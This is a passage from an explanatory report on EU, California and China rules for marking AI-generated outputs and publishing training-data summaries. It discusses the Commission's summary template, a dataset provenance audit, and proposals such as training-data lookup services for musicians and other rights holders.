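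By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Suno is on neither list, although the Act's marking duty applies to music generators whether or not they sign.

### The public summary of training content

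Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Under the Act, the summaries should be detailed enough to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Act also directs the Commission to respect trade secrets.

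The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A jointly trained model such as GPT-4o meets these criteria, and so do large image and video generators. A model that generates only music might not. Its developer would then have to mark the songs it generates but not describe the recordings used to train it.

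The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The developer first states which modalities the training data include and gives the amount of each in broad bands. For text, the top band is anything over 10 trillion tokens. The developer then describes the sources:

| Source | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones and a general description of the rest |
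| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and in which modalities |
| Websites | The crawlers used, the period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users | Which of the developer's services supplied data, and in which modalities |
| Other AI models | Which models generated synthetic data |

A final part covers how the developer respected opt-outs from text and data mining and removed illegal content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

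This is more than developers usually volunteer. OpenAI describes the data behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 in broad terms that roughly match three rows of the table, without naming any dataset or website. Microsoft AI, by contrast, links to a public summary for MAI-Image-2.6.

Even a complete summary gives little information about individual works. A developer that collected audio from 200,000 domains would have to list only the 20,000 that supplied the most. A large video platform would appear as a single line, which could stand for one recording or 50 million. The accordionist's own website, with 40 recordings, would probably not appear at all. If his label had licensed the recordings, the summary would show only that the developer had used licensed audio.

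*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that signatories to a separate code for general-purpose models agree to publish information about their web crawlers. The accordionist could also look for those crawlers in his website's visitor logs. A visit would suggest that the developer had copied his recordings, though the developer might have discarded them before training.

### What the source records leave out

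A summary of training data can only be as good as the records it is based on. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre et al., 2024) covers nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, traced each dataset back to its original source and compared the dataset's licence with the source's terms.

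Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used ones carried restrictions on commercial use. The record of these restrictions was lost as people collected, edited and repackaged the material. For example, a research group might take speech from a video platform whose terms forbid commercial use, cut it into short clips and release the collection under a permissive licence. A developer who read only that licence would think the clips could be used commercially. Even if the developer named the dataset in its training data summary, a speaker in one of the clips would still have to find out where the dataset came from.

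Longpre and colleagues also found that web crawls, synthetic data and social media platforms, especially YouTube, had overtaken all other sources since 2019. This shift makes the gaps harder to fill, because a person who uploads a video may not own the music in it, and a synthetic recording reflects whatever its generator learned from earlier recordings.

The audit does not show that 80% of this material was used unlawfully, because a website's terms are not the same as copyright, and an exception may permit the copying. The audit also covered only public datasets, so it can't show whether developers keep better records of their private ones.

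### Between the mark and the summary

Article 50 requires outputs to be marked as synthetic, and Article 53 requires a description of the sources used to train the model as a whole. As the ferry advertisement shows, neither requirement links a particular output to particular sources.

| Question | Mark on the clip | Training summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI generate or alter the clip? | Yes | No answer |
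| Which model made it? | Only if the provider adds this | No answer |
| Which large websites supplied training data? | No answer | Partial list |
| Did the training data include the accordionist's recordings? | No answer | Usually no answer |
| Did those recordings influence this tune? | No answer | No answer |

The two documents together don't answer the last question. If the mark identifies the model and the model's summary lists a video platform, the accordionist learns that his recordings could have been in the training data of the model that made the tune, but so could those of millions of other musicians.

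### California and China

California and China also have separate rules for outputs and training data.

| Place | Marks on outputs | Public description of training data |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Text, images, audio and video, since 2 August 2026 | General-purpose models, since 2 August 2025 |
| California | Images, audio and video, since 2 August 2026 | Generative AI systems, since 1 January 2026 |
| China | Text, images, audio and video, since 1 September 2025 | No general duty to publish one |

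California postponed its marking rule, which was due to start in January 2026. The rule applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires more detail than the EU's code, since the hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. Large online platforms will have to show users such provenance data from 2027.

California's training-data law requires developers to summarise the sources or owners of their datasets, and to say whether the datasets include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Like the EU's template, it requires developers to describe their datasets but not to list the works in them.

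China requires a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public, plus metadata that identifies the provider and the item. Platforms have to check for this metadata and warn users about suspected AI content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to get training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, but providers owe this duty to regulators, and the rules don't give musicians a list of training data to search.

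### Should the law demand more?

Creators have a strong reason to want a list of the works used in training, because without one they may not know whom to ask for payment or whether a developer respected their opt-out. GEMA's case against Suno was easier because Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs. If a developer neither confirmed nor denied training on a musician's song, the musician would first have to prove that it did, which only the developer can check.

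Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret, because a full list would show competitors which material they had paid to collect, license or filter. They also object to the cost, since a web crawl contains billions of files, many without a title or a known author. The audit by Longpre and colleagues supports this point but suggests that the problem grows each time someone repackages data without keeping its records. Requiring developers to keep source records from now on would be cheaper than reconstructing them later.

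A duty to name the works behind each output would be much harder to meet. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. At 2.3 hours per image, the time the 2024 unlearning method took on a small generator, attributing them all would take about 55 million chips running around the clock, if each calculation used one chip. Fast attribution, at 0.019 seconds per image, would need only about 126. But that speed came from searching only 100,000 photographs. Even with unlimited computing power, the existing scores would not be accurate enough to support a legal right to payment.

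Requiring developers to offer a lookup service would be more practical. A rights holder would submit a photograph or recording, and the developer would say whether a matching file was in the training data. OpenAI has used image fingerprints to remove opted-out pictures from GPT-4o's training data, so searching for copies is feasible for at least some media. The developer would not have to publish its whole training set, but it would need to limit bulk queries so that competitors couldn't reconstruct it.

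Such a service, like OpenAI's fingerprints, would miss captions written about a picture, and a match would not show that the file influenced any particular output. But other musicians could learn from a match that their songs were in the training data, which is what Suno conceded to GEMA, and could then compare the generator's songs with their own.
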